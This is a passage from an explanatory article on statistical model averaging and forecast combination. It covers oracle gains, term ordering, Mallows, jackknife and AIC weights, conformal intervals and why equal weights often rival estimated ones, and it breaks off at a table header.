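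How much the best average improves on the best single model depends on the share of terms at the noise level, not on their number. The table below follows the structure of Cui and Yang's examples, with 100 terms exactly at the noise level in every row. The strong terms are so strong that each adds 1 to the risk of both the best average and the best single model.

| Other terms | Selection oracle | Averaging oracle | Gain |
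|---|---|---|---|
| 10 strong | 110 | 60 | 45% |
| 100 strong | 200 | 150 | 25% |
| 10 strong, 10,000 with strength 0.01 | 210 | 159 | 24% |
| 10 strong, 100,000 with strength 0.01 | 1,110 | 1,050 | 5% |

Averaging reduces the error by between 50 and 60 in every row. Strong and weak terms make the relative reduction smaller, because they add almost the same error to both oracles. If every term is very weak, averaging has almost no advantage, even when the terms together matter a great deal.

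A term's strength grows in proportion to the number of observations, so a given term does not stay at the noise level. With 100 times as much data, the five strengths in the first example would become 10,000, 400, 100, 25 and 1, and the gain would fall from 18 to 9 per cent. With 10,000 times as much, it would be 0.2 per cent. If a finite list of fixed terms describes the process completely, the gain must eventually disappear. It can last only if new terms keep rising to the noise level as old ones pass it, which happens when the process has endlessly many small influences and no manageable model includes them all. Misspecification therefore matters even among nested models, although the exponential case shows that it is not enough by itself to make the gain last.

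### When the terms come in the wrong order

Someone has to decide the order in which terms enter the models, and nobody knows their true strengths. A strong term that comes late can enter only together with all the weaker terms ahead of it. Cui and Yang show how to calculate both oracles' risks for any order:

1. Start with each term after the first in a block of its own.
2. Whenever a block is followed by a stronger one, merge the two and give every term in the merged block their average strength.
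3. Repeat until the block averages only fall.

The formulas min(a, 1) and a/(1 + a) then apply to every term, where a is now the average strength of the term's block. The limit of one half and the result on signals near the noise level also still hold. The next table shows the results of the procedure for the same five terms in four different orders.

| Order of strengths | Selection oracle | Averaging oracle | Gain |
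|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 4, 1, 0.25, 0.01 | 4.26 | 3.50 | 18% |
| 4, 100, 1, 0.25, 0.01 | 4.26 | 3.67 | 14% |
| 100, 0.25, 4, 1, 0.01 | 5.01 | 3.86 | 23% |
| 0.01, 0.25, 1, 4, 100 | 6.00 | 5.77 | 4% |

Both oracles have their lowest risk when the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest, and their highest when that order is reversed. Reordering the terms can raise or lower the relative gain from averaging. Swapping the two strongest terms does not affect the selection oracle, which includes both, but it raises the averaging oracle's risk because that oracle can no longer give the weaker of the two a smaller g. In the third row, a weak term comes before a useful one. This raises the risk of both oracles, but the selection oracle's risk rises more because it must include the whole block of terms or none of it.

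Cui and Yang also give an extreme example, in which the first nine of ten terms are useless and the last has a strength of 9. The selection oracle has an error of 10 whether it uses only the first term or all ten, and the averaging oracle has an error of 5.5. The gain is 45 per cent, the most that ten terms allow. But if the useful term had come first, both oracles would have had an error of 1. A large gain may therefore reflect only a poor ordering of the candidates, in which case it would be better to reorder them. Cui and Yang have developed a way to estimate the gain from data for a given order, but a forecaster who finds a large gain should still check whether the order explains it.

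### Biases that cancel

The limit of one half does not apply to models that are wrong in different directions. Suppose two models estimate the same quantity from n observations, each with a variance of 1/n, but one is 1 too high on average and the other is 1 too low. Either model alone has a risk of 1 + 1/n. The biases cancel in the equal average, which leaves a risk of at most 1/n. With 100 observations, that is at most about a hundredth of either model's risk, and the ratio approaches zero as n grows. Peng and Yang treat this advantage as obvious, and they chose nested models to find out how much averaging helps without it.

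Real candidate models are rarely this convenient, but averaging them can still improve on the best one by more than the nested limit. In Hendry and Clements's simulation of two investigators with positively correlated variables, an equally weighted average of their forecasts removed three-quarters of the better model's error, excluding noise.

For non-nested models in general, the maximum gain has no formula as simple as the share of signals near the noise level. Cui and Yang do not resolve this case, because the answer would have to account for how the models overlap and how their errors covary. It seems clear that adding a model can raise the maximum gain if its errors are of a different kind, but not if it is just a larger or smaller version of the same regression.

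### Guarantees for methods that learn from data

The oracles use information that no forecaster has. Le and Clarke (2022), in *Model Averaging Is Asymptotically Better Than Model Selection For Prediction*, examine averaging methods that use only data. Despite the title, the main theorems prove that averaging is no worse than its component models as the sample size approaches infinity, under conditions that differ between methods. They don't specify the size of any gain.

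- For Mallows averaging, the candidates are nested linear regressions, and what they leave out must vanish as the list grows. The estimated weights approach the best weights, so the oracle argument applies: the best weights cannot do worse than a weight of 1 on a single model.
- For Bayesian model averaging, one of the candidates must be true. Its posterior probability approaches 1, so the average turns into the true model and ties with it. Le and Clarke extend this to lists without a true model, provided that the posterior probability settles on the candidate closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. They note that this candidate may not be the closest in squared error, and if it isn't, another candidate could forecast better than the average.
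- For stacking, a weighted sum of the candidates must approximate the process ever more closely as candidates are added, and the candidates' predictions must be uncorrelated with one another. The risk of stacking then falls to the level of the noise. A single model keeps some extra risk unless it is itself the truth, so here the average really does win.

These theorems also assume independent observations, so they are less directly relevant to forecasting a time series. The condition for stacking is demanding because the combination of models must be right, even if every individual model is wrong.

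Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov (2008), in *Learning by mirror averaging*, set a more modest target, which is to do nearly as well as the best of M candidates using n independent observations. They treat the candidates as already fitted, so the only remaining problem is to choose or weight them. They prove that, under squared error, any rule that picks a single candidate can fall short of the best one by an amount of order

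√(log M / n).

Their averaging method falls short by at most order (log M)/n. The constants differ, so we can't compare this directly with the selector's shortfall for a given sample, but the averaging bound shrinks much faster as n grows. Four times as much data halves the selector's worst-case shortfall and cuts the averaging bound to a quarter. *Greedy Model Averaging* gives the same two rates in n for misspecified models, 1/√n for selection and 1/n for averaging.

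The worst case for selection is when all the candidates miss the target by nearly the same distance, in unrelated directions, and one is better by a margin too small to detect reliably with n observations. Selection then often picks the wrong candidate, and the error is larger by that whole margin. Averaging depends little on identifying the best candidate, because the errors offset each other. With two such candidates, the equal average has about half the squared error of either. Selection does much better when one candidate is clearly ahead.

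Mirror averaging, the method that Juditsky and colleagues use, updates the candidates' weights after each observation. Each candidate's weight is proportional to exp(−L/β), where L is its total loss so far and β is a constant that controls how fast the weights react. The final weights are the mean of the weights from all the steps, so a late run of luck has less influence. Juditsky and colleagues also cite a bound for an earlier version of the method that aims to match the best average instead of the best candidate. That bound's error allowance is of order √(log M / n), so the guarantee is weaker than the one for matching the best candidate.

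## Do weights estimated from data keep the advantage when every model is wrong?

Forecasters have to estimate the weights from the same limited data they use to fit the models. Errors in the weights reduce the gain that the best weights would bring, and sometimes eliminate it. The most common frequentist methods base the weights on AIC, the Mallows criterion or cross-validation.

### AIC weights

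AIC weighting gives each model a weight proportional to exp(−AIC/2), rescaled so the weights add to one. If two models' AIC scores differ by 2, the better model gets 0.73 and the other 0.27. If they differ by 10, the better model gets 0.993. Selecting by AIC would use only the better model in both cases, so AIC weighting is a smoothed version of selection.

AIC weights ignore how the models' errors are related, because AIC scores each model separately. Hendry and Clements describe two investigators who each omit a variable that the other uses. If the noise variance is 1 and the omissions add 0.5 and 1, the models' error variances are 1.5 and 2. With 100 observations, their AIC scores differ by about 29, which gives the worse model a weight of less than one in a million. But the best weight on it is one-third, which would reduce the error variance added by the omissions from 0.5 to 0.33.

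Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, prove that if one candidate in a fixed list of linear models is closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, its AIC weight approaches one exponentially fast, even if that candidate is wrong. AIC weights therefore provide a hedge only while the data cannot clearly distinguish between the models.

### Mallows and jackknife weights

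Hansen (2007), in *Least Squares Model Averaging*, chooses all the weights together by minimising an estimate of the average's own squared error. For M linear regressions, where model m has k_m coefficients, the Mallows criterion is

C(w) = (sum of squared residuals of the averaged fit) + 2σ²(w₁k₁ + … + w_M k_M).

The first term measures how well the average fits the data, and it is small when the models' errors offset each other. On its own it would favour large models, because least squares fits some of the noise. The second term penalises this. The sum in brackets is the effective number of coefficients, so an equal-weight average of a model with three coefficients and a model with seven has five effective coefficients.

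The penalty is 2σ² per coefficient because fitting noise makes the sum of squared residuals too small by that amount. Adding it back gives, on average, the true squared error plus an amount that does not depend on the weights. This is exact only for weights fixed in advance, and choosing the weights with the lowest score brings back some overfitting. Forecasters also have to estimate σ², usually from a large model. A standard optimisation routine then finds the weights, many of which are often zero.

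The criterion measures errors within the sample, but forecasters care about future errors. Liu and Kuo (2014), in *Model Averaging in Predictive Regressions*, show that for a stationary series the MSFE is approximately the expected squared error within the sample plus a constant, so the same weights minimise both.

Jackknife model averaging, which Hansen and Jeffrey Racine introduced in 2012, replaces the penalty with cross-validation. Every model predicts each observation from a fit to all the other observations, and the forecaster chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors of the averaged predictions.

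Unlike ordinary cross-validation, jackknife model averaging scores the combined predictions, so it accounts for errors that offset each other. It also allows the noise variance to differ between observations, which the Mallows criterion does not. Least squares models don't need to be refitted, because dividing each ordinary residual by one minus the observation's leverage (its influence on its own fitted value) gives the same result as refitting without that observation. *Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Model Averaging for Conditional Generative Models* (2026) reports that later variants drop larger blocks of data or use other loss functions.

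Qu and colleagues show that if only one mix of a fixed list of linear models has the lowest expected loss, jackknife weights approach that mix, with errors that shrink in proportion to 1/√n. So for the two investigators, the jackknife weight on the worse model should settle near one-third.

### What it costs to estimate a weight

The simplest case has two nested models, where the larger adds one term. The Mallows weight on the larger model is then

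1 − 1/F,

or zero if F is below 1. F is the usual F-statistic, the fall in the sum of squared residuals from adding the term, divided by σ². A selector using the Mallows criterion switches to the larger model when F passes 2, where the averager gives each model half the weight.

As before, the best weight on the larger model is a/(1 + a), or equivalently 1 − 1/(1 + a), where a is the term's strength. The Mallows weight uses the second formula but replaces 1 + a with F, a noisy estimate that equals 1 + a on average. The table below gives the resulting risk in multiples of the noise level, assuming normal errors and a known σ².

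| Strength of term | Always include it | Mallows selection | Mallows averaging | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.64 | 1.45 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.27 | 1.41 | 0.90 |

Averaging beats selection in the first three rows but loses in the last because it still shrinks a strong term that a selector nearly always keeps in full. The best single model in hindsight has a risk of 0 in the first row and 1 in the others, and averaging beats it only at a strength of 1. In the other rows, estimating the weight adds more risk than the best weight could remove.

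Averaging usually works better with longer lists of nested models. The total weight on the models that contain a term cannot rise from one term to the next, so the data on each term also help to determine the weights of neighbouring terms.

### Hansen's simulation

Hansen tested the Mallows method on a regression with infinitely many terms, so every candidate was wrong. The coefficients shrank at one of three speeds. In the slowest case they were proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a pattern that gives the best average a lasting advantage. The samples had 50, 150, 400 or 1,000 observations, and the number of nested candidates rose with the sample size from 11 to 30. Hansen also varied the share of the outcome's variance that the regression could explain, from 10 to 90 per cent.

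The simulation compared AIC selection, Mallows selection, AIC weights, BIC weights and Mallows averaging, with 100,000 samples for each setting. Hansen divided each method's risk by that of the best single model.

- The two selection methods had similar risks, and AIC weights did better than AIC selection.
- Mallows averaging had a lower risk than AIC weights, except that the two nearly tied in large samples when the coefficients shrank fastest.
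- In many settings, Mallows averaging had a lower risk than even the best single model.
- BIC weights did better than Mallows averaging when the sample was small and the regression explained little. They did relatively worse as the sample grew, and in many settings their risk was much higher than that of the other methods.

Estimated weights can therefore keep enough of the advantage to beat the best single model when every candidate is wrong. But the design suits Mallows averaging because the terms enter in the right order, the noise has constant variance and the observations are independent. Forecasters cannot count on any of these conditions.

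### What "asymptotically optimal" means

Hansen also proved that Mallows averaging is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of its squared error to that of the best weights on the same candidates approaches one as the sample grows. The theorem covers nested regressions, with weights restricted to multiples of 1/N for some fixed N. Other statisticians later extended it to continuous weights and non-nested models, but with limits on the number of candidates.

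This does not limit the absolute size of the error. If every candidate omits a variable and the omission adds 5 to the squared error, the best average also has that 5, and a method with an error of 5.01 counts as nearly optimal. Ando and Komaki (2023), in *On High-Dimensional Asymptotic Properties of Model Averaging Estimators*, derive a formula for the risk of an average. In the formula, each pair of models contributes a term for the signal that both omit, so anything that all the candidates omit appears in every pair's term.

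The theorem applies only when every candidate of fixed size is wrong. The table above helps to explain this unusual requirement. Under Mallows averaging, a useless term (strength zero) adds 0.33 to the risk, however large the sample is. Suppose the true model has three coefficients and a risk of 3, and the only other candidate adds one useless term. The average then has a risk of 3.33, which is 11 per cent too high, and more data do not reduce the excess. When every candidate is wrong, the best average's risk, measured in multiples of the noise level, keeps growing with the sample, and the risk added by estimating the weights can become negligible by comparison.

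*An Asymptotic Theory for Least Squares Model Averaging with Nested Models* (Fang, Yuan and Tian, 2022) confirms that Mallows averaging with models of fixed size is not optimal when one of them is true, because it keeps giving weight to models that are too large. *On Asymptotic Optimality of Least Squares Model Averaging* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) finds that replacing the 2 in the penalty with log n restores optimality for the expected squared error if the true model does not grow too fast. If the true model has a fixed size, this change does not restore optimality for the error in an individual sample.

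An optimality theorem can be almost worthless if it limits which models may be averaged. Peng, Li and Yang (2023), in *On optimality of Mallows model averaging*, show that one well-known version of the theorem rules out lists that include the best-sized nested model. A forecaster who follows this restriction averages only models that are too small, and the error can then fall more slowly as the sample grows than it would under ordinary model selection. Peng, Li and Yang also prove that the restriction is unnecessary for nested models if the coefficients do not shrink too fast. In that case, Mallows averaging over all the nested models does about as well as the best average in large samples.

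The order of the terms matters more. If nobody knows which regressors are important, the natural candidates are all possible subsets of them. Peng and colleagues prove that no method can then match the best average in general, and that none can achieve averaging's large-sample advantage over selection. Peng (2025), in *Mallows-type model averaging*, adds that the worst-case ratio of any method's risk to that of the best average grows at least in proportion to log p, where p is the number of regressors. The paper also gives error bounds for Mallows averaging that hold at any sample size, which the older theorems did not provide.

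### When the average turns into a selection

Even with good weights, the hedge can disappear as data accumulate. Fang and colleagues consider nested models that are all underfitted, meaning that each omits terms it should include. The weight on the largest model tends to one, so averaging becomes the same as selecting that model, which is still wrong.

The formula for the best weight shows why. Suppose the larger of two models adds one term with a strength of 4 at 100 observations. The best weight on the smaller model is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. At 10,000 observations the term's strength is 400, and the best weight falls to about 0.25 per cent, because the extra coefficient now has almost no estimation error while the smaller model's bias has not changed. Hjort and Claeskens (2026) write in *Rejoinder to the discussants of the two JASA articles 'Frequentist Model Averaging'* that most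 sensible averaging schemes give the widest model nearly all the weight when the extra coefficients are far from zero.

Hansen (2014), in *Model averaging, asymptotic risk, and regressor groups*, applied Mallows averaging to the test scores of 8,871 young children, which the economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt had analysed with six nested regressions. For tests at about nine months of age, the largest regression received 97 per cent of the weight, partly because only that regression included birth weight and days premature. When Hansen rearranged the variables into eight regressions, with the most important variables entering early, the largest received 53 per cent and the fifth 21 per cent. The first average had therefore come close to selecting a single model because of how the list of regressions was built, and not just because of the sample size.

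Losing the hedge this way is not necessarily a mistake, because the smaller models have nothing left to add. But a long list of models offers little protection if nearly all the weight is on one of them. The gain from averaging can last with a fixed list if the models omit different things, as the two investigators' models do.

### Regressors in groups of four

When the coefficients stay fixed as the sample grows, terms that start near the noise level rise above it, so theorems that assume fixed coefficients are of little use for studying such terms. Many theorists therefore assume that the coefficients shrink in proportion to 1/√n, which keeps each term's strength constant relative to the noise. Liu and Kuo make this assumption because it keeps squared bias and variance comparable in size, so the trade-off between them remains in the large-sample formulas.

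Hansen finds that Mallows averaging beats the full model, the one with every regressor, if the noise has constant variance and each model adds at least four regressors to the one before. This holds whatever the true coefficients are. The order in which the groups of regressors are added affects the size of the gain but not whether there is one.

The condition comes from the theory of shrinkage. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein showed how to improve on least squares by pulling a whole set of estimates towards zero by a common factor calculated from the data. With two models, the smaller of which sets all the coefficients to zero, Mallows averaging is the same calculation with a slightly stronger pull. If the second model has k coefficients and the weights may go outside the range from zero to one, the average has a risk of

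k − k(k − 4) × E(1/S),

where S is the fall in the sum of squared residuals divided by σ². The full model has a risk of k. The average is therefore worse with fewer than four coefficients and better with more than four. At exactly four they tie, and keeping the weights between zero and one gives averaging a small advantage. James and Stein's own version pulls less hard and needs only three.

Grouping terms greatly reduces the risks in the earlier table. When four terms enter together, Mallows averaging has a risk per term of 0.14, 0.70, 0.99 and just under 1.00 at average strengths of 0, 1, 4 and 9. When the same terms enter one at a time, the risks are 0.33, 0.86, 1.45 and 1.41. Grouping helps because the forecaster estimates one weight from four coefficients instead of one, which makes the weight more accurate.

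Hansen checked the result in simulations with twelve regressors. Averaging in groups of four always had a lower mean squared error than the full model, while averaging over all the nested models sometimes had a higher one. When Hansen reversed the order of the regressors, so that the least important came first, the grouped method still beat the full model, but by less. In an autoregression with twelve lags, however, the full model beat the grouped method in small samples if the series was highly persistent. This exception matters to forecasters because many economic series are persistent.

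Groups also have to be larger if the noise variance varies. If the highest variance is 1.5 times the lowest, the sufficient group size rises from four regressors to twelve, or to six with a modified penalty. The theorem covers only nested models, and its benchmark is the full model, which a good method for selecting a single model might also beat.

### A true model with a weak signal

Averaging can help even when one candidate is true and the forecaster knows which. *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models* (Clark and McCracken, 2006) averages a true model with a smaller one that omits some of its variables. The omitted variables do affect the outcome, but so weakly that estimating their coefficients may not be worthwhile. The best weight on the smaller model is again 1/(1 + a), where a is now what the extra variables explain divided by the error from estimating their coefficients. If these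 two quantities are equal, the best weights are one-half each. As before, the gain from averaging fades as data accumulate.

Clark and McCracken tested this on 10,000 simulated series that resembled US quarterly inflation. The smaller of two models used only past changes in inflation. The larger one added five terms for the output gap (how far output is from its normal level), labour costs and import prices. Both models had 80 quarters of data before the first of 40 forecasts. The table gives each forecast's MSFE divided by the smaller model's.

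| Effect of the five extra terms | Larger model | Estimated weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 to 1.08 | 1.019 | 1.000 |
| Signal equal to noise | about 1.00 | 0.980 | 0.973 |
| As strong as in US data | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.874 |

In the middle row, estimating the weights removes about a quarter of the possible gain. In the top row, the average is slightly worse than the smaller model, but it avoids most of the loss from using the larger one. In the bottom row, the average is better than both models, though it improves on the larger one by less than one per cent. These gains are modest, and equal weights came within about one percentage point of the estimated ones throughout.

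Forecasters sometimes estimate weights by regressing outcomes on past forecasts. Clark and McCracken prove that with nested models, the weight estimated this way does not converge to the best weight as the sample grows, and they find that it is often far too high or too low.

### Intervals for an averaged forecast

An averaged forecast also needs a range around it. The usual formulas assume a correct model, and the estimated weights add uncertainty of their own. Qu and colleagues avoid both problems with conformal inference, a way of building intervals by comparing a possible outcome's error with past errors. The simpler of their two main versions works as follows for a 90 per cent interval:

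1. Fit the models and estimate the weights on half the data.
2. Forecast the other half with the resulting average and record the absolute errors.
3. Add to the new forecast, and subtract from it, an error large enough to cover 90 per cent of those on record. With 75 recorded errors, this is the 69th smallest.

If the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the interval contains the outcome at least 90 per cent of the time in any size of sample. This holds for any of the weighting methods above, even if every candidate model is wrong. Time series are not usually exchangeable. For them, coverage approaches 90 per cent only as the sample grows, and only if the process is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties do not change over time.

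Qu and colleagues tested the intervals on Hansen's 2007 design, with 150 observations and 16 misspecified models, and on simulated stock returns with 100. Coverage was close to 90 per cent or above in both. But a valid interval can be too wide to be useful if the average is poor, because its past errors are large. The basic method also gives intervals of roughly the same width in calm and volatile periods. A refinement adjusts the width to the expected variance, though it made the intervals noticeably wider on average in the first simulation.

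The paper also applies the intervals to two real data sets, with adequate coverage in both. For 414 house prices in Taipei and 63 models, estimated weights gave more accurate predictions than equal weights. But equal weights were more accurate for the US equity premium, the return on shares above a safe interest rate, where the candidates were 20 regressions with one predictor each.

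## Why do equal weights often forecast as well as estimated ones?

Equal weights have also forecast better than estimated ones for series other than the equity premium. In 2004 James Stock and Mark Watson compared weighting schemes for forecasts of output growth in seven developed countries. Steel notes that the best schemes often made little or no use of past data. Stock and Watson called this recurring result the forecast combination puzzle. It is puzzling because equal weights are one of the possible choices, so the best weights can never do worse than equal ones. The result doesn't show that either kind of average beats the best single model.

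### The optimal weights

Suppose two models make unbiased forecasts whose errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂. Bates and Granger showed that the MSFE is lowest when the weight on the first model is

w = (σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂).

The second model gets the rest. The denominator is the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. For a longer list the formula is

w = Σ⁻¹ι / (ι′Σ⁻¹ι),

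where Σ is the covariance matrix of the forecast errors and ι is a column of ones. In words, the forecaster inverts the matrix, adds up each row of the inverse, and divides each row's total by the sum of all the entries.

If the two models' error variances are 1 and 1.5 and the covariance is 0.5, the first model's optimal weight is (1.5 − 0.5)/(2.5 − 1), or 2/3, and the second model's is 1/3. The weighted average has an error variance of 0.833. Equal weights give 0.875, which is 5 per cent more. The better model alone has a variance of 1, so equal weights achieve three-quarters of the possible reduction.

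For any weight w on the first model, the variance is

0.833 + 1.5 × (w − 2/3)².

Small mistakes in the weight therefore raise the variance very little, but a weight estimated from a short record can be far from the best one. If the errors are normal, stable and independent over time, estimating w by least squares from T past forecasts raises the variance, on average, by 1/(T − 2) of its minimum. That is 10 per cent with 12 past forecasts, 5 per cent with 22 and 1 per cent with 102. Equal weights do better until the forecaster has 22 past forecasts, or five and a half years of quarterly data.

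### Estimation error

Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis offered an explanation of this puzzle in 2009, using the case where equal weights are the best and any other estimate is a mistake. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) restates their result. In this case, estimating the weights raises the mean squared forecast error by roughly the average squared gap between the forecast with estimated weights and the one with equal weights.

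Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, discuss Smith and Wallis's other conclusions. One is that forecasters who do estimate weights should ignore the covariances and weight each model by the inverse of its MSFE. In the example above, this gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a variance of 0.840, close to the minimum, with less to estimate. Another is that with many forecasts, the small loss from weighting them equally can be smaller than the loss from errors in estimating so many weights. Smith and Wallis also found that in one of Stock and Watson's examples, the simple average's lead was too small to matter in practice.

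Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, compared equal and estimated weights on GDP forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, starting in 1980. The comparison covered 9,015 groups of three forecasters with at least 15 quarters in common. Elliott estimated each group's weights on the first two-thirds of its record and tested them on the rest. Equal weights had the lower error in 64 per cent of groups in the test period, although they had always done worse on the data used for estimation, often by a wide margin.

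Elliott and Liao later repeated the exercise for forecasters with about 40 or more quarters in common, and equal weights did better in only about half of 6,648 groups. Longer records should make estimated weights more accurate, so this result fits the explanation, although the two exercises also cover different years.

### Weights that depend on the forecasts

The formula for the optimal weights treats them as fixed numbers. Claeskens and colleagues point out that estimated weights are random and often come from the same data as the forecasts. The combination can then be biased even if every individual forecast is unbiased. With two models, the bias equals the covariance between the first model's weight and the difference between the two forecasts.

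Suppose the first model's forecast is 2 higher than the second's half the time and 2 lower the other half. If the first model's estimated weight is 0.6 when its forecast is higher and 0.4 when it is lower, the combination is 0.2 too high on average. Adding a constant to the combination can remove this bias, but the forecaster then has to estimate the constant too.

Randomness in the weights usually raises the variance of the combined forecast as well. If the weights are independent of the forecasts, the bias disappears, but the variance still rises by the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. Claeskens and colleagues conclude that estimated weights may do worse than equal weights, or even worse than the individual forecasts.

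Wang and colleagues describe a large-sample result that seems to contradict this, in which estimating the weights adds neither bias nor variability to the combination's performance. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because a result about very large samples would not show a loss that occurs mainly in small ones. In the two-model example, the loss from estimating the weights is serious with 12 past forecasts and negligible with 1,000.

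### How much there is to gain

Estimation error can explain why equal weights often do as well as estimated ones only if the best weights have a small advantage over equal weights. Elliott calculates that estimating weights for m forecasts from T observations raises the mean squared forecast error by a proportion of about (m − 1)/T, and asks how often the potential gain from the best weights is larger than that.

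In many cases, estimating the weights brings no gain over equal weights. Equal weights are exactly optimal whenever the sum of a model's error variance and its error covariances with the other models is the same for every model. This can be true even if some pairs of models have more correlated errors than others.

Elliott then looks for the worst case for equal weights, assuming that all models have the same error variance, no errors are negatively correlated and no optimal weight is negative. Under these conditions, the loss from equal weights exceeds the minimum by at most 11 per cent for three forecasts and 25 per cent for four. The worst case for three occurs when two models have uncorrelated errors and the third model's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each of theirs. The best combination then averages the first two and drops the third. If the first two have a correlation of 0.4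 and the optimal weight on the third is still zero, the excess is below 5 per cent. Most of the correlations in the survey were higher than 0.4.

Elliott checked the trade-off by simulating four forecasts, with 40 observations for estimating the weights and 40 for testing them. Estimating the weights is expected to raise the error by 3/40, or 7.5 per cent. The table also includes a method that averages the forecasts in every subset of two or more and keeps the subset whose average had the lowest past error.

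| Possible gain over equal weights | MSFE of equal weights, relative to estimated weights | MSFE of best past subset, relative to estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.930 | 0.999 |
| 12.5%, optimal weights near a subset average | 1.050 | 0.975 |
| 12.5%, optimal weights more uneven | 1.051 | 0.987 |
| 20% | 1.124 | 0.963 |

The results for equal weights are close to the possible gain minus the accuracy lost by estimating the weights. Averaging a subset was never the worst method here. In the survey data, it was the worst of the three methods in 12 per cent of groups, equal weights in 29 per cent and estimated weights in 59 per cent. Equal weights were most often the best, however.

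Elliott and Liao drew correlation matrices at random under similar restrictions, and most of the possible gains were below 5 per cent. With seven forecasts and 100 past observations, nearly all the gains were smaller than the expected loss in accuracy from estimating the weights, which was 6 per cent. With 200 observations, about 90 per cent of the gains were still smaller than the expected loss.

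These results depend heavily on the assumption that the models are about equally good. That assumption is reasonable for professional forecasters, since bad ones tend to drop out of a survey, but not for every list of candidate models. Estimating the weights can improve the forecast much more when one candidate is very poor, as in the earlier example of six nested regressions.

### Tests that favour the simple average

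Researchers may also fail to notice when estimated weights are better. In the two-model example, someone who knew the optimal weights would still need about 220 forecasts to have a 50 per cent chance of showing that they beat equal weights in a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level.

Frazier and colleagues show that the problem is worse when the weights are estimated. They simulated a series in which each value depends on the previous two, and combined two models, each using one of those values. They used half of each sample for fitting and half for testing. When the best weight on the first model was 0.25, the test rejected equal weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000 observations. When equal weights were the best, it almost never rejected them, although a 5 per cent test should do so about one time in twenty.

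They trace this to the usual two-step procedure, in which forecasters fit each model separately and then estimate the weights. Under this procedure, the test statistic doesn't follow the normal distribution that the standard test assumes. They propose estimating the models' coefficients and the weights together to minimise the combination's loss. They find that this beats equal weights except in trivial cases, and that it removes the puzzle in an application to daily S&P 500 returns.

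Joint estimation changes what the forecaster is averaging, though. In Hendry and Clements's case of two investigators who each omit a variable, it could double both coefficients, so that the equal average of the two inflated forecasts would match the full model's forecast. The forecast improves because the forecaster has built a larger model, not because they have hedged between two existing ones. Joint estimation is also impossible when the forecasts come from a survey or from somebody else's software.

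Weak tests can explain why estimated weights rarely show a significant advantage, but they less convincingly explain Elliott's survey results, where equal weights had the lower measured error in nearly two-thirds of groups.

### Matching the best model or improving on it

Qian and colleagues argue that the puzzle arises partly from using the wrong kind of weighting method. Some methods are designed to match the best candidate, and others to improve on all the candidates by finding the best weights. With K candidates and T forecasts, trying to match the best candidate adds estimation error of order (log K)/T, while looking for the best weights adds error of order K log(1 + T/K)/T when T is larger than K². With 10 candidates and 200 forecasts, these are about 0.01 and 0.15, ignoring constants.

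They compared two methods in simulations with 100 observations, using the first 60 to fit the models and the last 20 to score the forecasts. One method, AFTER, aims to match the best candidate model. It updates the weights after every forecast, cutting a model's weight exponentially as its squared errors accumulate. The other method aims to find the best weights by regressing the outcomes on the forecasts.

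- When one candidate was the true model and the other only a constant, AFTER did better than equal weights or about as well. Regression did worse than equal weights when the signal was less than about a third as strong as the noise.
- When each candidate omitted a variable that the other used, equal weights beat AFTER, because the average was better than either model. Regression beat equal weights if the signal was strong and lost to them if it was weak.

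A researcher could therefore find the puzzle in either case by choosing the wrong method. Qian and colleagues also suspect that some of the evidence reflects publication bias, since a paper is more surprising when a simple method beats a sophisticated one. Researchers often screen out poor models before comparing weights, which favours equal weighting of the rest.

Forecasters often don't know which case they are in. Qian and colleagues suggest using AFTER to combine the simple average, the original AFTER forecast and the regression forecast. In the simulations, this combination came close to AFTER in the first case. In the second, it followed equal weights when the signal was weak and regression when it was strong.

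### Pulling the weights toward equality

A compromise between estimated and equal weights can do better than either. Statisticians call this shrinkage toward equal weights, and Francis Diebold and Peter Pauly proposed methods for it in 1990. The table shows the percentage by which each method's error variance exceeds the minimum in the earlier two-model example.

| Past forecasts | Estimated weights | Equal weights | Halfway between |
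|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10% | 5% | 3.75% |
| 22 | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 52 | 2% | 5% | 1.75% |
| 102 | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |

Shrinking an estimated weight halfway toward an equal weight cuts its random error by half and its variance by three-quarters. It also leaves the weight, on average, half as far from the best weight as an equal weight would be. With plenty of data, however, it is better to shrink less.

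Diebold and Minchul Shin (2019) extended the idea to long lists of forecasts with the "egalitarian lasso". It chooses the weights that minimise

(sum of squared past errors) + λ × (sum of |wᵢ − 1/N|).

The second term penalises unequal weights. Setting λ to zero gives an ordinary regression, and a large enough λ gives the simple average. A "partially egalitarian" version first discards some forecasts and then pulls the weights on the rest toward equality.

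Lee and Lee (2026) tested these methods and a new one in *Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization*. They used monthly US data from 1960 to 2019 to make 119 forecasts of each target series, each from a regression on a different predictor over a rolling window of 120 months. They then used 480 months to estimate the weights and 120 to test the combined forecasts.

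Lee and Lee's own method starts from the simple average and adjusts it using forecasts whose deviations from it help predict its errors. A model gets more weight if its forecasts tend to be above the average when the average is too low. They use deviations because the raw forecasts are highly correlated, which makes it hard for the lasso to pick out the useful ones. One version uses boosting, which finds the most helpful deviation and makes a very small adjustment in its direction, repeating this up to 3,000 times.

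The table gives each method's MSFE divided by that of the simple average, so figures below 1 are improvements.

| Series | Regression, 1 month ahead | Partially egalitarian lasso, 1 month | Partially egalitarian lasso, 3 months | Lee and Lee's boosting, 1 month | Lee and Lee's boosting, 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
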